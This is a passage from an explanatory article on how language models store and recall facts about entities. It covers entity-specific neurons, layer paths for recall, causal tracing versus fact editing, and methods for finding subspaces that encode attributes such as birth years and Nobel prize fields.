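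The score does not compare Obama with other people. The generic activations come from the last token of each prompt, often a word like "in", so a neuron that responds to every politician's name would also score highly. But the ranking picked 197 different neurons for the 200 entities, so probably few of them respond to such broad categories.

The small number of prompts is a bigger worry. The paper lists 100 attributes but says localisation used only two prompts per entity, which it acknowledges can make the result for any one entity unstable. With two prompts, the standard deviation can be tiny by chance, which inflates the score. A neuron with z values of 3.0 and 3.1 scores about 186, while one with values of 9 and 11 scores 100.

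Even so, 99% of the top-ranked neurons in Qwen2.5 7B are in layers 0 to 5, which contain only about a fifth of the model's neurons. Obama's is neuron 10941 in layer 2, and Donald Trump's is neuron 11948 in layer 1. The two exceptions, in layers 22 and 27, are the neurons for "Power" and "Saw". The concentration in early layers fits the timing of the enrichment stage.

### Suppressing the neuron

A consistently active neuron may still have no influence on the answer. To test whether it does, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor α, lowered in steps from 1 (no change) to −3. They call this *negative ablation*. The neuron writes nothing at 0, and at −3 it writes three times its normal output in the opposite direction.

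The researchers measured recall by the log-probability of the correct answer, scaled so that 1 is the model's normal recall and 0 is its recall when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. At α = −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. The model could still write fluently.

They then applied the test to all 200 entities. For 131 of them, suppressing the neuron caused a substantial loss specific to that entity without destabilising the model. All 131 neurons are in layers 1 to 5. None of the 16 winners in layer 0 passed.

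Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall, but reversing a neuron disrupts the model more than removing it. Suppose Obama's neuron normally adds 2 units along some direction and other neurons add 4. Removing the neuron leaves 4, which may be enough for the right answer. Multiplying its contribution by −3 turns it into −6 and lowers the total to −2. The model would then fail even though the other neurons had supplied most of the information. The test shows that the neuron writes along a direction that matters for Obama and little for Trump, but the model may still have other sources for the same facts.

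In the sample, suppression worked less often for people (26 of 48, or 54%) than for places (56 of 82, or 68%). Among the people, it worked for 11 of the 16 with one-word names, such as Rumi and Krishna, but only 15 of the 32 with longer names. It failed for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali, so even a famous person may not have a neuron that passes the test.

### Activating the neuron without the name

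If the Obama neuron gives access to facts about him, turning it on should make those facts available in a prompt that never mentions him. The team replaced the name in PopQA questions with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and intervened at the position of "X" in three steps:

1. They ran prompts containing the real name and estimated the neuron's usual activation, v.
2. At "X", they set all the neurons in that layer to their average activations over many entities. This tells the model, roughly, that X is some entity or other.
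3. They changed the one selected neuron from its average, m, to m + α(v − m), where α now sets the strength of the intervention.

The researchers used only the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test, with two questions about each. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. Given the real name, the model got 109 of the 262 questions right, and the researchers tested activation on those 109.

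With the right neuron turned on, the model answered 63.3% of the questions correctly. In each of two controls, it answered 1.8% correctly, or 2 questions out of 109. One control stopped after the second step, leaving "X" as an average entity, and the other activated a different entity's neuron. The controls rule out that the wording of the question, or any strong disturbance at "X", is enough to produce the right answer.

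This is the most striking result in the paper, although the set-up makes it easier to achieve. "X" already resembles an entity, so activating the neuron only has to turn a generic entity into a particular one. The team also used the best of nine strengths, from 1 to 200, for each entity. If m is 0.5 and v is 6.5, a strength of 1 gives the normal activation of 6.5, but a strength of 200 gives about 1,200, far more than the name itself would produce. Yona and colleagues accept that choosing the best value makes the result optimistic.

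Luck in choosing the strength probably can't explain most of the gap. If a wrong neuron succeeds 1.8% of the time at one strength, nine independent attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, well below 63.3%. Scoring only first tokens is also lenient, because "United Kingdom" would pass when the right answer is "United States".

A stricter test for each entity required the intervention to restore the answer's probability to at least 30% of its level with the real name and to beat both controls by a margin. One neuron was enough for 74 of the 131 entities, and using the five highest-ranked neurons raised the total to only 75. So 74 of the original 200 entities, or 37%, have a single neuron that passes both the suppression and the activation tests.

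All 200 entities are popular. The six early layers have roughly 114,000 neurons in total, fewer than the number of people with Wikipedia pages, so Qwen can't have a separate early neuron for every person it may store facts about. The model may have single neurons for famous people and recall less famous ones through overlapping groups of neurons, but the experiments don't test this.

### Other models

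Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B to follow instructions barely changed which neuron corresponded to which entity. The instruction-tuned version had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, including Obama, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. This would be expected if the neurons form during pretraining and later tuning leaves the early layers mostly unchanged.

The evidence is weaker in Qwen3 8B, a newer model from the same family. Its top neurons are also in early layers, but the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so the team presented London and Paris instead because they gave a cleaner separation. Choosing the example after seeing the results makes it less persuasive. In other model families, few entities passed both tests:

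| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Also passed activation with the top five neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo looks best after Qwen, since activation worked for 62% of the entities that passed suppression, slightly more than Qwen's 57%. But in the paper's OLMo example, suppression also lowered recall about the control entity. The abstract says the top neurons are mostly in early layers in every model, yet the appendix says they are spread more broadly and deeper in these four families than in Qwen.

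Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be responsible. The architecture or training method could matter too. In an earlier comparison by Choe and colleagues, Qwen models also differed from GPT and most Llama models.

### The person or the word

The most ambitious claim is that these neurons encode a person's identity, regardless of how the name is spelled. Most variants of Barack Obama's name were traced to neuron 10941. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a neuron that detects only the surname would give the same result for variants that misspell only "Barack".

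Two other examples are stronger evidence, because a detector for one particular token couldn't produce them. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" both led to neuron 11955 in layer 2, although they have no word in common. Versions of "Paris" in several scripts all led to neuron 231 in layer 1. But these are only two examples, neither is a person, and in the four other model families the top neuron stayed the same in only 30% to 50% of such tests.

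The paper's own map of the 200 entities contains a further test. In four pairs, one entity's name forms the end of another's:

| Pair | Top neurons |
|---|---|
| Troy / Helen of Troy | the same one, in layer 2 |
| Madrid / Atlético de Madrid | the same one, in layer 2 |
| Japan / Empire of Japan | the same one, in layer 1 |
| Mexico / New Mexico | different ones, in layers 1 and 4 |

Japan and the Empire of Japan are arguably the same country at different times, so a neuron that identifies a single entity could respond to both. Helen of Troy and Troy are clearly different entities, as are a Madrid football club and the city itself. The most natural explanation is that the neurons shared by these last two pairs respond to the last word of the name. They might instead respond to a broader topic, such as anything to do with Madrid, but then they still wouldn't identify a single entity.

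The suppression test doesn't remove this ambiguity. The Madrid neuron passed for both the city and the club, so it counts as specific to each. The Troy neuron passed for the city but failed for Helen, so the most consistent neuron at her name apparently isn't the one that matters most for facts about her.

A last-word detector would be unsurprising in such early layers. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Many of the active neurons in the early layers detected particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Some of their output also removed information about the token that triggered them, which may be related to the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues saw at the ends of names.

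The New Mexico neuron shows that some neurons respond to more than the last word of a name. It is three layers later than the Mexico neuron, which gives attention more layers to bring in "New". Vicuna likewise took several layers to get from "Wales" to Diana. But the New Mexico neuron may detect only the words, since nobody has shown that it also responds to the state under another name.

Some of the film titles support the same reading. The localisation prompts for *Cars*, *Up* and *Seven* have the form "The purpose of Cars", with nothing to indicate a film, so a neuron that is consistently active on them could be responding only to the word. The neurons found for all three titles passed the suppression test. However, a neuron can pass without representing the film itself, because damaging the model's processing of the word "Cars" would also damage its recall of facts about the film.

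Using Trump as the control leaves open whether the neuron represents Obama himself or only his surname. Trump shares no part of Obama's name, so suppressing either kind of neuron would leave recall about Trump intact. Michelle Obama would be a stricter control. If suppressing neuron 10941 damaged recall about her as much as about her husband, the neuron would be a surname neuron. Will Smith and Michael Jackson, whose neurons also passed, would make good test cases because many other people share their surnames.

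### One neuron or one of several

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments or published a reply to them. Other studies from 2026 bear on how much a top-ranked neuron can show. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested again whether the activity of certain neurons predicts when a model will make up an answer. It did, and suppressing these neurons changed the model's accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But the neurons represented larger clusters whose members behave alike, and none of them recurred across all three question sets. The stability ranking also keeps one neuron from a long list, so it too could be selecting one member of a cluster.

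Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B carry out steps such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these sets changed the model's answer. When Yona and colleagues tested the same model, activation worked for only 5 of 40 entities, even when they activated five neurons. The five neurons always came from a single layer, so the test would miss a group spread over several layers.

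A group of neurons can also give a misleading impression of its strongest member. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to find groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. They looked only at the last position of each prompt, so their method was not designed to find neurons that act at a name in the middle of a sentence. One group of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

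The researchers switched off almost all the other neurons in those six layers, then removed the six in every possible combination. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons and 4.56 with none. With only the strongest neuron, it was 0.68, so that neuron was almost sufficient. Yet removing only that neuron left the divergence below 0.07, because the other five could make up for it.

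An Obama neuron could behave the same way. Turning it on might be enough to retrieve facts about him, even if several other neurons, or whole layers, could retrieve them without it. But not every group has such backups. Shilov and colleagues found that removing one neuron from another group, which copies names and other items from earlier in the text, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Setting α = 0 is the informative test of whether Obama's neuron has backups, because it removes the neuron's contribution without also counteracting everything the other neurons write.

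## Several layer paths to Angela Merkel's mother tongue

If Barack Obama's neuron has backups, some may be in other layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for redundancy across layers by asking which ones must process a name before a model can recall a particular fact about the person. Their main example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

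They call a set of layers that is enough to produce the right answer an *attribute-computation path*. A path is minimal if removing any one layer from it stops the model from producing the right answer. A fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths.

The method changes only how the model processes the name's tokens. The other tokens, including "is", where the model predicts the answer, pass through every layer as usual. A path therefore shows how much processing the name needs, but not where the rest of the computation takes place.

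### Locking and isolating

The researchers use an operation called *lock* to find where the path can end. They copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into all later layers at the same positions. The name then gets no further processing, but later tokens can still read it. When they lock an early layer, the model continues with an uninformative word such as "The". The earliest layer at which locking produces "German" is layer 9, which is called the *sufficient layer* for the fact because no later layer has to process the name.

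Another operation, *isolate*, tests which of the layers up to that point the model doesn't need. It uses a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", where the name has the same number of tokens but the answer is "English". The first layer on a candidate path receives Merkel's token embeddings, and each later layer on the path receives the output of the previous layer on the path. The skipped layers receive the vectors from the Gates prompt, so any later token that attends to the name at a skipped layer gets information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

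Layers 0 to 9 alone allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B allow more than four billion. The researchers therefore used a greedy search, which takes the longest jump that works and then repeats the process from there:

1. Starting from the embeddings, a jump straight to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English".
2. A jump to layer 4 works, so layer 4 joins the path.
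3. From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8, which joins the path too.
4. The search ends when it reaches layer 9, or earlier if locking the newest path layer already gives "German".

The table shows what each layer receives at the name's positions in these tests.

| Layer | Embeddings to layer 5 | Embeddings to layer 4 | Layer 4 to layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Gates | Gates | Gates |
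| 4 | Gates | Merkel's embeddings | Merkel's embeddings |
| 5 | Merkel's embeddings | previous layer's output | Gates |
| 6 and 7 | previous layer's output | previous layer's output | Gates |
| 8 | previous layer's output | previous layer's output | output of layer 4 |
| 9 | previous layer's output | previous layer's output | previous layer's output |
| **Answer** | English | German | German |

A jump also has to work when the researchers lock the name at layer 9, which stops later layers from repairing the damage.

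### How much processing a name needs

Hochman and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly with a single-token answer. They call the path that ends at or before the sufficient layer the *primary* path.

| Primary paths | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
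| Average sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length, counting the embeddings as one step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |

For most facts, the name needs no processing beyond the early or middle layers, which agrees with the earlier evidence on enrichment. For a few facts, the name needs processing until layer 15 or even 20.

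The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better than Llama. Two-thirds of Llama's primary paths skip no layers, so in Llama the name usually passes through the first five or six layers in order.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model stores a fact across the parameters of several layers, but the path lengths alone don't establish this. By their definition, a path layer may retrieve part of the fact, prepare the name for retrieval, or convert the result into a form that later tokens can use. Some early layer has to combine "Angela" with "Merkel" whatever the question is, so in a path of five layers, a single layer could supply "German" while the other four prepare the name or convert the result.

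The test also checks only whether "German" is still the top prediction, so a layer counts as unnecessary even if skipping it greatly lowers the probability of "German". Many skipped layers may still contribute to the prediction in an ordinary run.

### When the final vector is not enough

Locking layer 9 leaves Merkel's own vectors in place at layers 0 to 8, where later tokens can read them. To test whether the final vectors are enough on their own, the researchers used them in all the later layers but put Gates's vectors in the earlier ones. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the primary paths and Qwen on 56.05%.

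Interference from the Gates vectors can't be the main reason for these failures. Another test removed those vectors by copying Merkel's final vectors into every layer, including the early ones. Llama still failed in 37% of cases, and Qwen's failures rose to 62.65%. More likely, some later tokens read the name in the early layers and depend on the form it normally has there.

The researchers tested this more directly by separating two functions of a path layer. It can transform the vectors at the name, and its attention heads can carry information from the name to later tokens. They fed a path layer Gates's vectors but restored its output at the name to what it would have been for Merkel. Processing at the name could then continue, but that layer's attention heads could carry only information about Gates from the name to later tokens. In 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's,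 at least one layer had to pass on information about the right person. Those paths were longer, with 7.4 steps in Llama versus 4.4 for the rest.

About 15% of all paths needed this transfer at layer 0, where the name is represented only by its token embeddings. This surprised the researchers, because no layer could have retrieved the fact by then. One possible explanation is that the model takes a shortcut, using "Merkel" directly at a later token to predict "German" because the surname sounds German. Saynova and colleagues showed that such shortcuts could account for many correct CounterFact answers, and mother tongue is an easy fact to guess this way. The model might also copy the name to later tokens and do part of the lookup there.

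The model's answer still nearly always depends on the name's final vectors. When the researchers let the path run to its end and then replaced the name's vectors with Gates's in all later layers, the model stopped giving the right answer in more than 99% of cases. This fits *Relation Before Entity* (2026), which found that the relation begins to control the prediction at the last position in the middle layers, and the entity only in the late ones. The fact is thus available at the name's position well before the model uses it to choose an answer.

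### Whether the model identifies Merkel first

Hochman and colleagues tested whether models identify a person, such as Angela Merkel, before looking up a fact about them, such as her mother tongue. For almost 2,000 multi-token names in each model, they applied Patchscopes to the final name token at each layer on a path and checked whether the model wrote the full name. It did so for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, and even less often for the alternative paths.

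They conclude that recall often happens without a distinct identity state that Patchscopes can detect. This question may not require one, because a vector that represents a German politician is enough to produce "German", even if it doesn't distinguish Merkel from Helmut Kohl.

But the tool may also miss identities that are present. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used the same Patchscopes prompt on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must work out that the performer is John Lennon. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could recover the unnamed entity from the last token of the first part, here "Imagine", in 46% of cases, and it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average. They searched all layers and sampled three continuations each time. Hochman and colleagues searched only the layers on a path, and Llama's primary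 paths end at layer 4.61 on average, so many names may become recoverable only after the path has ended.

The wording of the Patchscopes prompt matters too. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) asked a model to repeat a multi-token word, given only the vector at its last token. The model failed at every layer for just 22.6% of the words. The choice of tool can matter even more. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to read a company's chief executive from GPT-J's vectors, a linear probe succeeded 5.0% of the time and a Patchscopes prompt 47.8%.

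So the low rates show that the model can rarely write out the name by the time it has the fact, but a vector could single out Merkel without letting the model spell her name. The entity cells in Qwen2.5 7B, nearly all of them in layers 0 to 5, could do this. A more informative test would be to lock the same layer and ask several unrelated questions about Merkel, such as what her party is and what she studied. If the model still answered them all correctly, the vector would have to contain much more than her nationality.

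### Alternative paths

Hochman and colleagues looked for backup paths by running the search again without requiring it to stop at the sufficient layer. Because the search always takes the longest jump that works, this second search favours later layers. It found a path different from the primary one for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

A path counts as an alternative if it differs at all from the primary path, but most of these paths differ substantially. In Llama, they end at layer 13.93 on average, about nine layers later than the primary paths, and skip an average of 6.46 layers. In Qwen, they end at layer 18.06 and skip 10.4 layers on average. Deeper layers can therefore still produce the fact when the name bypasses many of the layers that normally process it.

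The researchers could also combine the start of a primary path with the end of an alternative one. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. In some hybrids, several layers on one path performed the same function as a single layer on the other.

Earlier work found redundancy among neurons. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate sets of neurons that support the same fact. Suppressing both sets together substantially lowers the probability of the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that differently structured circuits can perform the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

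However, copies of a fact are not always interchangeable. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for the neurons and attention heads that support one fact in one question format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, removing these components lowered accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, such as multiple choice, by at most 8%. They found similar patterns for other facts, including which instrument a person plays. A model may therefore use one path to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and another to choose her language from a list.

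Elhelo and colleagues also found signs that a model can access these other copies when it reasons in writing. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the components for a landmark's country cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first.

It's unclear whether the model ever uses the deeper paths to Merkel's mother tongue unless researchers intervene. In an ordinary run, the model's representation of her name already contains the fact by layer 14, so the later layers may have nothing to add. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative paths could be left over from training.

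The depth of these paths also depends on what the researchers patch in. When they filled the skipped layers with the latest vectors from Merkel's own path instead of Gates's, the primary paths barely changed, but the alternative paths ended later, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The researchers suspect that Gates's vectors force the model to compute the fact earlier so that it can override the conflicting information. The number of steps was more stable, at 8.99 compared with 9.47 in Llama.

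A more basic concern is that long jumps produce vectors that never occur in the model's normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's normal activations all lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. In small artificial networks, such vectors activated hidden pathways that the network didn't use on ordinary inputs, and these pathways produced exactly the behaviour the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues stress that unusual vectors can also be harmless, but the problem could plausibly arise in an alternative path that skips ten layers.

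The greedy search has the opposite weakness, since it tries few of the possible combinations. The hybrids show that it missed some working paths. So the study probably underestimates how many paths a researcher can force the model to use, and it doesn't establish how many the model uses by itself.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Redundancy may help explain a puzzle about editing facts in a model. Meng and colleagues used their causal tracing results to design ROME, an editing method that alters one weight matrix in a single MLP layer so that the layer writes a new fact when it detects the name. They chose layer 6 for GPT-J. If tracing shows where a model stores each fact, editing should work best at the layer where tracing finds that fact.

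Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers and measured

edit success = (probability after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the false answer from 2% to 98% scores 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98. Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13), and the correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

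Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy name, using four editing methods. In those tests, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

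Tracing can also place the same fact at different layers depending on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed a fact about where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 12, 16 or 20. How closely tracing matches editing success varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream.

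Hochman and colleagues suggest that editing works wherever it changes a step that the name has to go through, even if another layer holds the fact. A change at layer 4 could alter Merkel's mother tongue even if layer 8 supplied "German", because layer 8 depends on layer 4's output. This explanation is plausible for the early layers, although Hochman and colleagues edited no facts themselves. It doesn't easily explain why ROME also worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers. If GPT-J resembles Llama and Qwen, a name needs no processing that late, so the edit must overwrite a fact already there. Hase and colleagues had proposed this kind of override, which they summarise as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their account, an edit at one layer cancels information that other layers have added.

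More recent results suggest that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing a whole dataset at one fixed layer. With a variant of ROME on CounterFact, the fixed layer scored 98.7% in GPT-2 XL and 99.95% in Llama 2 7B, compared with 100% for individually chosen layers. On WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, the scores in GPT-2 XL were 89.0% for individually chosen layers, 82.6% for the fixed layer and 68.9% for a layer chosen by causal tracing. If each fact had to be edited on its own path, a fixed layer should do much worse, unless most paths share a layer.

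A successful edit also doesn't prove that the edited component normally holds the information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca 7B rather than facts about people. Probes had picked out 16 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and the best possible edits to those heads made the model about as truthful as training all of its attention layers did. Equally well-optimised edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them that was enough.

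## Finding the subspace for a birth year or a Nobel Prize

The vector at the final token of Karl Popper's name holds his birth year along with everything else the model stores about him, so swapping the whole vector or editing a whole layer can't isolate the birth year. To isolate one attribute, researchers look for a subspace in which the vectors differ between people with different values of that attribute. They then check that changing the vector within that subspace changes the model's answers about that attribute but not its other answers.

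### Directions that follow a birth year

Birth years are convenient for finding a subspace because they have a natural order. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested whether models represent birth years, death years and four properties of places, such as population, along directions that follow that order. For each property, they sampled 1,000 popular entities and asked a model questions like "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the model's answer, right or wrong, and the vector at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

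They then used *partial least squares regression* (PLS), which finds directions along which the vectors vary together with the answers. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common alternative, finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, without using the answers.

Take four invented people in a three-dimensional stream, after subtracting the average vector from each:

| Birth year | Vector |
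|---|---|
| 1870 | (4, −1.8, −2.4) |
| 1890 | (−4, −0.6, −0.8) |
| 1910 | (−4, 0.6, 0.8) |
| 1930 | (4, 1.8, 2.4) |

PCA would pick the first coordinate because it varies most, but that coordinate is useless for predicting birth years, since the oldest and youngest people share the value 4. To find the first PLS direction, multiply each vector by the person's birth year minus the average, 1900, and add the results:

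−30(4, −1.8, −2.4) − 10(−4, −0.6, −0.8) + 10(−4, 0.6, 0.8) + 30(4, 1.8, 2.4) = (0, 120, 160)

Dividing by the length, 200, gives w = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The values of w·x are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the formula 1900 + 10(w·x) gives all four years exactly. Adding 2w to the vector of the person born in 1910 produces (−4, 1.8, 2.4), and the formula then gives 1930. Real vectors are noisier, so PLS repeats the procedure on whatever the first direction leaves unexplained.

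The table shows how well PLS predicted the models' answers. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the regression explains.

| Model | Birth year: best R² | Directions for 95% of it | Death year: best R² | Directions for 95% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.75 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 3 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 6 | 0.82 | 4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.91 | 4 | 0.84 | 4 |

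When the researchers shuffled the years among the entities, PLS found no predictive subspace. Four directions are a tiny fraction of the 5,120 dimensions in Llama 2 13B's residual stream, and fewer than the 20 that Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues used to separate whole entities. But models may use far fewer dimensions than they have. Heinzerling and Inui cite estimates that other models use about 10 to 70, which would make a four-dimensional subspace less remarkable.

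### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added multiples of each one to the activations of 100 entities they had left out of the regression. They did this in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. The weight α runs from −1 to 1, a range chosen to match the values in the training data, and 0 means no change. Llama 2 13B gave these answers for Popper, whose birth year is 1902:

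| α | Direction 1 | Direction 5 | Direction 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 | 1901 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 1906 |

The year changes in jumps as α changes. Direction 1 has the closest statistical relationship with the answers, but the year rises most consistently with α along direction 5. The researchers measured this consistency with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the year always rises with α. It was 0.91 for direction 1, 0.98 for direction 5 and 0.39 for direction 6. For birth years in general, the correlation averaged 0.84 over the 100 people. It measures only the order of the answers, so it can be high even if the years are far from what the regression would predict.

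Moving a person's representation along a birth-year direction also shifted the model's answer about their death year, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, because if Popper had been born in 2012, he could not have died in 1994. But the edits also affected unrelated properties. In Llama 2 13B, the correlation averaged 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model's birth-year direction may be part of a single subspace for small and large numbers of every kind, which the model converts into a year or a population depending on the question.

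### Learning which coordinates to swap

PLS finds directions by correlation and leaves the causal test until afterwards. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, trains on the causal test itself. Take Alan Heeger, a chemistry laureate born in 1936, and Jules Hoffmann, who won the prize in medicine and was born in 1941. To find a subspace for the prize field:

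1. Run the model on a question about Heeger's prize and on a text that mentions Hoffmann, and save their vectors x and y at the final name token.
2. Multiply both by a matrix R whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. This rotation keeps all the information but expresses it in new coordinates.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of Heeger's rotated vector with Hoffmann's.
4. Rotate back and let the model finish its answer about Heeger.

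As a formula,

x′ = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of Ry, remaining coordinates of Rx)

If W contains the first k rows of R, this is the same as x′ = x − WᵀWx + WᵀWy, an ordinary subspace patch. The new part is that DAS learns the subspace by gradient descent, adjusting R over many pairs of people to minimise −log P(medicine), the penalty for not giving the source person's answer. The model's own weights stay fixed.

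In two dimensions, let the rows of R be (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If Heeger's vector is (3, 4) and Hoffmann's is (−11, 2), their rotated vectors are (5, 0) and (−5, 10). Replacing Heeger's first rotated coordinate with Hoffmann's gives (−5, 0), which rotates back to (−3, −4). If the first rotated coordinate holds the prize field and the second holds the birth year, the model should now output "medicine" for Heeger's prize field and still output "1936" for his birth year. Both of the original coordinates changed, so a search that could only swap individual dimensions would have missed this solution.

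With DAS, the researcher has to try several values of k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace, using a mask that gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1.

The training objective rewards any subspace that produces "medicine", even one that held Hoffmann's whole identity. A similar problem arose in the original DAS experiments, with a network trained to judge whether one word entails another. A subspace matched the entailment relation perfectly, but closer inspection showed that it consisted of representations of the individual words.

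### Testing the methods on Nobel laureates

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to test for this gap. It includes 928 Nobel laureates with five attributes each, along with cities, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They tested Llama 2 7B on the 600 laureates it knew best, patching the residual stream at the final name token after layer 7. For a subspace meant to hold attribute A, they measured

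Cause = share of swaps after which the model gives the source person's value of A

Iso = share of other questions for which the model keeps the original person's answer

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

They also added a multi-task version of DAS, MDAS, whose training penalises changes to answers about other attributes. The table shows results for people left out of the training. The last column averages results over the five kinds of entity.

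| Method | How it selects the subspace | Cause, laureates | Iso, laureates | Disentangle, laureates | Disentangle, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | directions of greatest variation, filtered with a probe | 50.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | learned features, filtered with a probe | 33.6% | 62.9% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Adversarial probe | directions whose removal defeats a classifier | 27.0% | 84.7% | 55.8% | 48.8% |
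| Binary mask | individual dimensions, trained on swaps | 32.5% | 83.2% | 57.8% | 52.2% |
| DAS | rotated dimensions, trained on swaps | 36.6% | 74.3% | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| MDAS | the same, with a penalty for side effects | 34.0% | 87.6% | 60.8% | 60.1% |

A patch that did nothing would get a Disentangle score of about 50%, because its Iso would be near 100% and its Cause near zero. The sparse autoencoder did no better than that. One handicap is that an autoencoder reconstructs the vector imperfectly, so patching through it can disturb other information. MDAS scored highest, but for laureates it beat DAS only because it had fewer side effects.

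The average also hides large differences between attributes. For MDAS, the Cause scores were:

| Attribute | Possible answers | New people | Same people, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Prize field | 7 | 58.0% | 72.0% |
| Country of birth | 81 | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| Award year | 118 | 4.0% | 27.4% |
| Birth year | 145 | 2.0% | 12.3% |

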